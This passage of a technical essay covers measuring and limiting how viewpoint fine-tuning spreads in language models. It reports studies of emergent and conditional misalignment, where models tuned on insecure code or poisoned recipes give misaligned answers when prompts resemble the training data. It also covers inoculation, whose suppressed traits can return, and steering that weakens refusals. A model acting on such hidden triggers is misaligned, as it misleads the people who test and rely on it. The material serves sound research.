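The generation settings made little difference, but the prompt and the fine-tuning both did. For Gemma and Mistral, the measured effect of fine-tuning also depended on the prompt. Neutral datasets shifted the scores about as often as political ones. Across four models, four tasks and two scores, the shift from the starting model was statistically significant in 26 of 32 comparisons after neutral training and in 24 of 32 after political training.

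If a model shifts this way after training on political text, it would be a mistake to assume the politics caused it. But the comparison counts significant shifts without comparing their size or direction. Kamal and colleagues also chose the datasets by whether the text was political, not by which side it took, so there was no reason to expect the political data to move the models in any one direction. The result therefore doesn't rule out a special effect from one-sided data.

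Chen and colleagues' results are more convincing because tuning on opposed datasets moved models in opposite directions. A study with only one partisan dataset needs a neutral one for comparison.

### Control questions and control data

Neutral questions can help show whether style affects a judge's scores. The judge scored the wellness-voice model 0.27 more credulous on hobbies and games, probably because of its style. Subtracting this rise from the model's shifts on other topics roughly corrects for the effect. The rise on health then shrinks from 0.49 to 0.22, and the rise of 0.21 on general science disappears.

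A control question is useful only if the judge could detect a shift on it. One of Graham and colleagues' control questions is whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Neither answer is left-wing or right-wing, so a judge would probably give both a neutral score even if the model's politics had changed. An unchanged score on such questions rules out the possibility that the judge marks every answer further left or right after tuning, but it rules out little else.

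Control data covers the same subject in the same style without the slant, so it can be used to measure how much the subject and style shift a model's answers on their own. With academic economics, part of the rightward shift also appeared after balanced training. But with practical finance advice, right-leaning data moved answers on unrelated topics by an average of 0.13, while balanced data moved them by less than 0.01, so almost all of that shift must come from the slant.

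### How many answers, and which summary

Asking the same question many times reduces the noise from random sampling, but it doesn't make the set of questions more representative. The right-leaning economics model's rate of 28 percent extreme answers came from eight open questions, each asked 20 times. If the 160 answers were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 21 to 34 percent. The published interval of 7 to 48 percent is much wider because it is based on variation between questions rather than between individual answers. Adding eight more questions would narrow it, while collecting more answers to the same eight would have little effect.

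Sampling also doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same model. Kamal and colleagues trained three copies of each model on one of their datasets, and the copies' scores didn't differ significantly. Graham and colleagues seem to have trained only once on each dataset, so their intervals leave out variation between training runs.

The choice of summary can hide extreme answers. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT, put them to five newer models, and had three LLM judges label the new answers and ChatGPT's original ones. They summarised each model by its share of liberal answers minus its share of conservative answers, using the 883 conversations for which all three judges gave valid labels.

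| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT answers | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 |

Grok is the closest to ChatGPT in the last column, but it took a side in about a third of its answers, compared with a fifth for ChatGPT, and its answers on the two sides largely cancelled out. The labels still don't measure how extreme an answer is, since "liberal" covers both a slight preference and a tirade. A tester looking for caricature should also report the share of answers beyond some fixed point, such as where the most extreme tenth of the real group begins.

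Results also depend on the kind of prompt. Leading prompts test whether a model will write a view that the prompt suggests, while open prompts test which views it produces without that suggestion. This difference may be why the right-leaning and balanced economics models tied on leading prompts but not on open ones.

### Judges with their own lean

An LLM judge may have political leanings, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the resulting errors cancel out. If a judge places every answer 0.1 too far to the right, the measured shift between the starting model and the tuned model is unaffected, because both scores contain the same error. But the error matters when the tester compares a model with a fixed point, such as the middle of the scale or a party's real position.

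If a judge's political bias is uneven, it also distorts the measured shifts. The judge might rate mild conservative answers as extreme but correctly separate mild from extreme liberal ones. Right-leaning training would then seem to overshoot more than left-leaning training, even if both had moved the model equally far.

Tone can mislead a judge too. When Graham and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 with a description of an economist, its tone changed strongly, but its underlying political views shifted less coherently. Its responses still sometimes received high scores. The judge may have treated confident academic prose as evidence of ideology.

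GPT-4.1 was the judge in these experiments and the starting model for most of the tuned models. Graham and colleagues checked its labels of extreme answers against its scores on a continuous scale, and the two agreed on 92 percent of responses. Since both came from GPT-4.1, they could share mistakes. The researchers also read every answer it had labelled extreme and agreed with most of the labels. That check can find answers wrongly labelled extreme, but not extreme answers that the judge missed.

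Aldahoul and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral as judges. They hid the names of the models being judged, shuffled the order of the answers for each judge and accepted a label when at least two judges agreed. Models from all three companies had written some of the answers, so a judge could have favoured its own company's model. Requiring two votes limits the effect of one judge's bias, but not of a bias that all three share.

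The judges' average kappa was only 0.38, partly because most answers were neutral, which makes chance agreement common. For example, if each of two judges calls 75 percent of answers neutral, 20 percent liberal and 5 percent conservative, they will agree about 60 percent of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.38 then means they agree on roughly three-quarters of the answers. That may be enough to compare averages over hundreds of conversations, but it is a weak basis for calling a particular answer biased.

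Human raters from both political sides are a better check, especially on answers near the boundary between mild and extreme. Stray and colleagues' survey of Americans' approval shows that such ratings are feasible, although approval is not the same as accuracy. A tester could also give the judge two equally strongly worded answers, one for a policy and one against it, and check whether it scores them equally far from the middle.

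### The laboratories' political tests

AI companies run their own political tests, mostly to check whether a model treats the two sides equally. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses paired prompts. One prompt might ask for arguments in favor of a rent cap and the other for arguments against it, and an LLM judge compares the two answers for even-handedness. The test can catch a model that writes a full essay for one side and a short, weak paragraph for the other.

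A test of whether a model treats opposing sides alike could easily miss caricature that is equally exaggerated on both sides. For example, a model that writes a tirade against landlords and an equally fierce one against tenants would pass. This is a realistic failure because prompted models often exaggerate both parties at once.

OpenAI scores answers on five axes of bias: dismissing the user's view, escalating the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing political questions without good reason. The escalation axis comes closest to detecting exaggeration. It would penalise a chatbot that answered a mild complaint about rent with a call to abolish landlords. However, it compares the answer with the user's language, not with the opinions of real tenants.

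Balance is also the goal in both tests, which makes them hard to apply to a model deliberately tuned for a viewpoint. The charity's chatbot should favour the rent cap, so it ought to do badly on the paired prompts about rent whether it argues accurately or exaggerates. The tests would be more useful on subjects outside housing, where any new imbalance would suggest that the viewpoint had spread.

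### Finding shifts that nobody expected

Graham and colleagues chose their test categories by hand and acknowledge that they can't detect shifts they didn't anticipate. Adding real questions from users covers more subjects. Aldahoul and colleagues' collection included 66 questions about alternative histories of Nazi Germany, a subject few testers would think to include. The judges labelled 59.4 percent of Grok's answers to these questions conservative.

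Comparing word frequencies is the cheapest way to look for surprises, and it is how OpenAI measured ChatGPT's goblin habit. The method that Cheng and colleagues used to pick their persona words could also compare a tuned model with its starting model. For each word, it calculates the difference in log-odds between the two sets of texts and divides by the estimated uncertainty. For rare words, this is roughly

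z = log(rate in tuned model / rate in starting model) / √(1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the numbers of times the word appears in each set. The full method also adds some imaginary occurrences, based on how common the word is in other texts, so that a few chance appearances don't look important.

Suppose each set contains 100,000 words. If "elite" appears 30 times in the tuned model's answers and 10 times in the starting model's, z is 3.0, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the counts are 3 and 1, the ratio is the same but z is only 0.95. With 10,000 different words, about 250 could exceed the threshold by chance, so the tester should check any promising words on new answers. Word counts can also miss a complete change of opinion, since "taxes should rise" and "taxes should fall" share most of their words.

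An automated search can look for differences in meaning. A language model compares pairs of answers to the same varied prompts, one from each version of the model, and lists possible differences, such as one version blaming institutions more often. A judge then checks each possible difference on new answers without knowing which version wrote them. This check is essential because a language model prompted to find differences will probably list some even when there are none. Graham and colleagues leave automated discovery of unexpected shifts to future work.

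It is also possible to compare the models' internal activity. The tester runs the same unrelated text through both models and averages the difference in their activations:

d = average of [activation in tuned model − activation in starting model]

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2026) reports that such differences can reveal the subject of the training data. One way to find it is to add d to the model's activations while it writes and see what the text is about. For the charity's chatbot, the text might be about rent even when the prompt is unrelated to housing.

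This method requires access to the model's internal activity, so an outside tester could use it on Gemma 3 but not on GPT-4.1. It also works better for finding out what someone trained a model on than for measuring how its opinions changed. The charity couldn't tell from a strong trace of rent whether the chatbot's views on policing had moved. It also couldn't conclude from a weak trace that those views had stayed the same, because mixing generic examples into the training data can make the trace fainter.

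## Ways to keep a tuned viewpoint within its intended scope

Mixing generic examples into the training data is also the simplest way to try to stop a viewpoint from spreading. Other methods change the training objective, the instructions that accompany the examples, or the model's activations. A trainer that knows which part of training caused an unwanted habit can remove that part, as OpenAI did with its goblin reward. The tenants' charity can't remove the examples that shift its chatbot's answers about policing, because those examples also teach the chatbot to support a rent cap.

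### Mixing in ordinary examples

Graham and colleagues retrained their left- and right-leaning economics models on 200 economics answers mixed with 200 generic ones about programming, productivity and practical tasks. They again made four passes through the data, so each economics answer appeared as often as before. The left-leaning model kept about half of its average shift on unrelated topics (+0.10, compared with +0.19) and stayed to the left of the starting model in all ten main categories. The right-leaning model's average shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.02, and only its answers about the environment and science remained reliably to the right. Its safety score on the hard-right prompts rose from 0.60 to 0.78, compared with 0.86 for the starting model.

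Graham and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to GPT-4.1's left lean, which right-leaning examples have to overcome. This is plausible, but the undiluted datasets moved the model about equally far in both directions, so the lean would have to matter much more once the data was diluted. A second run with different generic examples would test whether the asymmetry is stable. A trainer should also check the answers about economics, because if mixing weakens those by the same proportion, it has made the viewpoint weaker rather than narrower.

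A tuned model can do well on ordinary questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even with 90 percent insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25 percent. With only 20 percent insecure code, it was still 22.3 percent. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless chats also misbehaved when a prompt resembled code.

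In another experiment, the harmless examples closely resembled the harmful ones. One-fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The safe recipes taught the model where not to give misaligned answers, but the data contained no harmless examples about fish or the sea.

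The charity could make the same mistake by mixing in examples about programming. Its chatbot might then answer a general question about policing as before but give a more left-wing answer when asked about police evicting a tenant. The charity would need training examples from just outside the chatbot's scope, such as neutral answers about eviction procedure or crime in rented housing. It should also include such questions in its tests.

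The choice of harmless examples also affects how many a trainer needs. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared ways of adding them to harmful training data for Qwen2.5 7B. Adding more ordinary examples reduced misalignment but made the answers less coherent. Examples chosen with a selection method worked well when they added as little as 5 percent to the data, and the model still learned its narrow task.

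### Holding other answers fixed

If training reaches the broad solution more easily, as Soligo and colleagues argue, a trainer can change the objective to make that solution costly. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, did this with a method called C3PO. It starts from one sentence of feedback, such as an instruction to answer specific Python questions with code alone, and builds a dataset in four steps:

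1. GPT-4 writes prompts to which the feedback applies, such as a request for a queue in Python.
2. GPT-4 also writes "near-scope" prompts, which look similar but shouldn't trigger the change, such as a question about C++ libraries. Unrelated prompts, such as one about the Haitian revolution, come from an existing dataset.
3. The starting model answers every prompt.
4. For the in-scope prompts only, the model revises its answer to follow the feedback.

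Training then prefers the revised answers to the original ones in scope, and imitates the original answers everywhere else:

loss = preference loss (in scope) + λ₁ × imitation loss (unrelated) + λ₂ × imitation loss (near scope)

The two λ values set how strongly training keeps the other answers from changing. For the charity, the in-scope prompts would be about rent, and the near-scope prompts might be about mortgages or gardening in a rented house.

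Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral 7B with 100 pieces of feedback. GPT-4, or a simple program where one was enough, scored how much better each new answer followed the feedback than the original did. For prompts outside the feedback's scope, the score is the size of the change in either direction, so lower is better.

| Method | In scope | Outside scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
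| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitating them while holding other answers fixed | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference training alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The model followed the feedback somewhat less closely with C3PO than with the simple prompt, but its answers outside the feedback's scope changed 70 percent less. Some of the remaining change of 0.15 may be noise, because random differences between two answers also count as change. Preference training alone did badly even on questions within the feedback's scope, perhaps because it damaged the model's answers in general.

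This result is old and comes from a small model, and much of the feedback was about format or tone, such as using more metaphors or less aggressive language. The later work on adding harmless examples also trains on cases where nothing should change. Neither shows how well these methods would keep a political viewpoint within its intended scope.

C3PO also does more to limit where a change appears than how strong it is. For the in-scope part, Stephan and colleagues derive an optimum that matches the earlier formula for a reward based on a persona's distinctive traits, except that the revised answers replace the persona's writing. A β below 1 therefore exaggerates whatever distinguishes the revised answers from the originals, so the charity's chatbot could leave policing alone and still call for abolishing private landlords.

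A stricter constraint outside the scope can make the model learn less well within it. When Stephan and colleagues made the model match the starting model's full probabilities outside the scope, instead of just imitating its answers, it followed the feedback much less well in scope. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* found a similar trade-off with a KL penalty, which reduced broad misalignment but also interfered with learning the narrow task.

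### Requesting the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the answers or the objective. The trainer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, fine-tunes as usual, and then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

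In the earlier example with two possible answers, if every training answer leans left, the push towards left-leaning answers is 1 − q, where q is the model's current probability of giving one. If the starting model gives a left-leaning answer 60 percent of the time, the push is 0.4. If a prompt telling it to be a committed left-winger raises that probability to 95 percent, the push falls to 0.05. The model then has little left to learn about being left-wing, and it may tie what it does learn to the prompt.

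Two experiments by Tan and colleagues support this account. In the one on insecure code, an instruction that mentioned the flaws prevented most of the misalignment, while a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention them failed to do so. In the other, they taught Qwen2.5 7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. A similar attempt to associate Alice with capital letters had a weaker effect, so learned associations don't always work.

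The experiment closest to viewpoint tuning used unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these tastes made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned, while training on popular tastes did not. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even though the answers in them weren't malicious, and the model kept its unpopular tastes.

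Inoculation may also reduce excessive strength. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2 7B on 24,000 persuasive but abusive replies from a Reddit debate forum. Four of the five instructions they tried, which asked for mean or harassing replies, made the tuned model less abusive than a comparison model that received a safety instruction only after training. An LLM judge also rated its replies slightly more persuasive, though the judge may simply prefer politer text. If the charity had only furious defences of the rent cap to train on, it could label them as furious and hope the model would learn the arguments without the tone.

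#### Choosing the instruction

Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that, before training, brings out the unwanted trait most strongly. In four settings, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait and how much it later helped ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The method can still be sensitive to wording. For keeping a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

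Some instructions fail because the starting model doesn't follow them. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that requests for bad advice often failed to produce it, possibly because the model refused. A model trained to stay politically neutral might also resist an instruction to be partisan, and the instruction would then offer little protection.

An instruction to be left-wing on every issue might also keep the chatbot from learning the one view the charity wants, because the instruction itself makes support for a rent cap more likely. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated against malice kept their narrow habits. But in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), inoculation reduced the insecure share of Qwen2.5 32B's coherent code from 27.8 to 9.7 percent. The charity could try an instruction that names left-wing views on crime and schools but leaves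 out housing. The experiments here concern languages, tastes, tone and misconduct, so they don't show whether this would work for an ideology.

#### When the trait comes back

An inoculated model can still show the unwanted trait when a prompt triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models misbehaved when given the training instruction again, and sometimes when given a harmless instruction with a similar form or even the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had also found that "You write secure code" brought out misalignment in a model inoculated against it. The charity's chatbot would probably have its own system prompt, such as "You are a helpful housing adviser", which might be similar enough to the training instruction to bring back left-wing answers on other topics. Training on answers the model had written itself, or on answers that included written reasoning, reduced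 the problem but did not remove it.

The same paper qualifies Betley and colleagues' control experiment, in which users asked for insecure code for a good reason and the model seemed to stay well behaved. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers when the test question also mentioned an educational purpose. The innocent request therefore limited where the misconduct appeared but didn't prevent the model from learning it. Persona inference still explains why ordinary tests didn't reveal the misconduct, although the model seems to have learned more than a helpful teacher's persona.

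Inoculation has done well in comparisons with other methods, but it has not always come first. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that marks risky examples with an invented term. The variant suppressed misalignment while letting harmless styles such as German or Shakespearean English carry over to new questions, but ordinary inoculation prompting did better. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) got better results from mixing in examples of a model's reports about itself than from mixing in harmless instructions or from inoculation. Using self-reports requires more training, because making them a third of the data increases the number of examples by 50 percent, whereas inoculation adds none. Self-reports and inoculation reduced largely different kinds of misalignment, and combining them also reduced the misalignment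 that appears only with a trigger.

### Steering the activations

A trainer can also represent the unwanted trait as a direction in the model's activations. The method comes from a 2025 paper called *Persona Vectors*, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how it works. Starting from a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, an automated process collects answers with and without the trait and subtracts the average activations:

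v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

It does this at several layers of the model and keeps the direction from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. A trainer could then screen a dataset before training by measuring how far each answer's activations lie along v and reading the highest-scoring answers.

Adding or subtracting the direction v can also change the model's behaviour. After training, subtracting a multiple of v while the model writes suppresses the trait. Preventative steering instead adds v only during fine-tuning. Because v already supplies the trait, fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it. This resembles inoculation but doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

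Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach. It removes the unwanted direction during training so that the model can't use it to fit the examples. If v has length 1 and h is an activation, the model works with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

where h · v measures how far h extends along v.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* tested a closely related method, called persona-orthogonal fine-tuning, on Qwen2.5 32B with insecure code. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 4.75 percent of the time. Keeping training away from the persona direction reduced this to 1.6 percent. Removing a random direction of the same size left it at 4.4 percent, so the choice of direction mattered. Inoculation produced no misaligned answers among those tested, but it also suppressed much of the insecure code, which persona-orthogonal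 training did not. Each method had only one training run, so these results can't establish which is better in general.

Steering can also have side effects. In the comparison on Qwen2.5 7B, applying persona vectors more strongly reduced broad misalignment but interfered with learning the narrow task, as the KL penalty had. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that earlier work favoured preventative steering because it preserved capabilities, but hadn't checked whether models still refused harmful requests. Studies of steering applied after training had already found that it could weaken refusals even when it had its intended effect. A trainer who steers a model away from partisanship should therefore also test whether it still refuses harmful requests.

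Finding a suitable direction for a political viewpoint may be difficult. If the charity asked a model for left-wing answers to calculate v, the answers would reflect the model's picture of left-wing people, which may be a caricature. Removing that direction might leave milder left-wing views in place. A direction calculated from all topics could also include support for the rent cap, so the charity should leave housing out of the calculation. Separating support for the rent cap from other left-wing views seems at least partly possible. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, freezing neurons shared by several political topics reduced the spread to other topics, while answers on the training topic still shifted.

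### Prompting instead of training

The charity could describe the viewpoint in a system prompt instead of changing the weights, but a prompt can also exaggerate it. When Graham and colleagues re-tested the consciousness data from *The Consciousness Cluster* by Chua and colleagues (2026), they also tested the untuned model with an instruction to pretend to be conscious. The prompted model showed the 20 related attitudes in 82.3 percent of cases on average, compared with 31.5 percent for the fine-tuned model, and scored higher on 18 of the 20. For example, it expressed resentment towards humans every time, while the fine-tuned model did so in 22 percent of cases.

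Prompting probably went further than fine-tuning partly because the prompt told the model to "pretend". That instruction calls for a performance, and stories about conscious machines offer many resentful ones to imitate. The fine-tuning data was also diluted with generic examples, which may have limited its effect. The result doesn't show which method came closer to the truth, because there is no population of conscious AI systems to compare the answers with.

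Putting example answers in the prompt gave a much milder result, close to that of fine-tuning. The charity might therefore do better to put a few moderate answers about rent in the prompt than to tell the model to be a passionate housing campaigner. Adding an instruction to hold mixed views is less reliable, because in Bang and colleagues' tests it mostly made the answers inconsistent.

A prompt can also state its scope, but the model may not follow it. In Stephan and colleagues' test, the simple prompt told Mistral 7B to apply the feedback only where it was relevant, yet the model's other answers still changed more than they did with C3PO. Having the model reason about relevance first halved those changes, but the model then followed the feedback less often where it did apply. A current model may keep to such limits better. The charity could check this easily by asking the same questions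 about policing with and without the prompt, and could correct any problem by editing the prompt instead of retraining the model.
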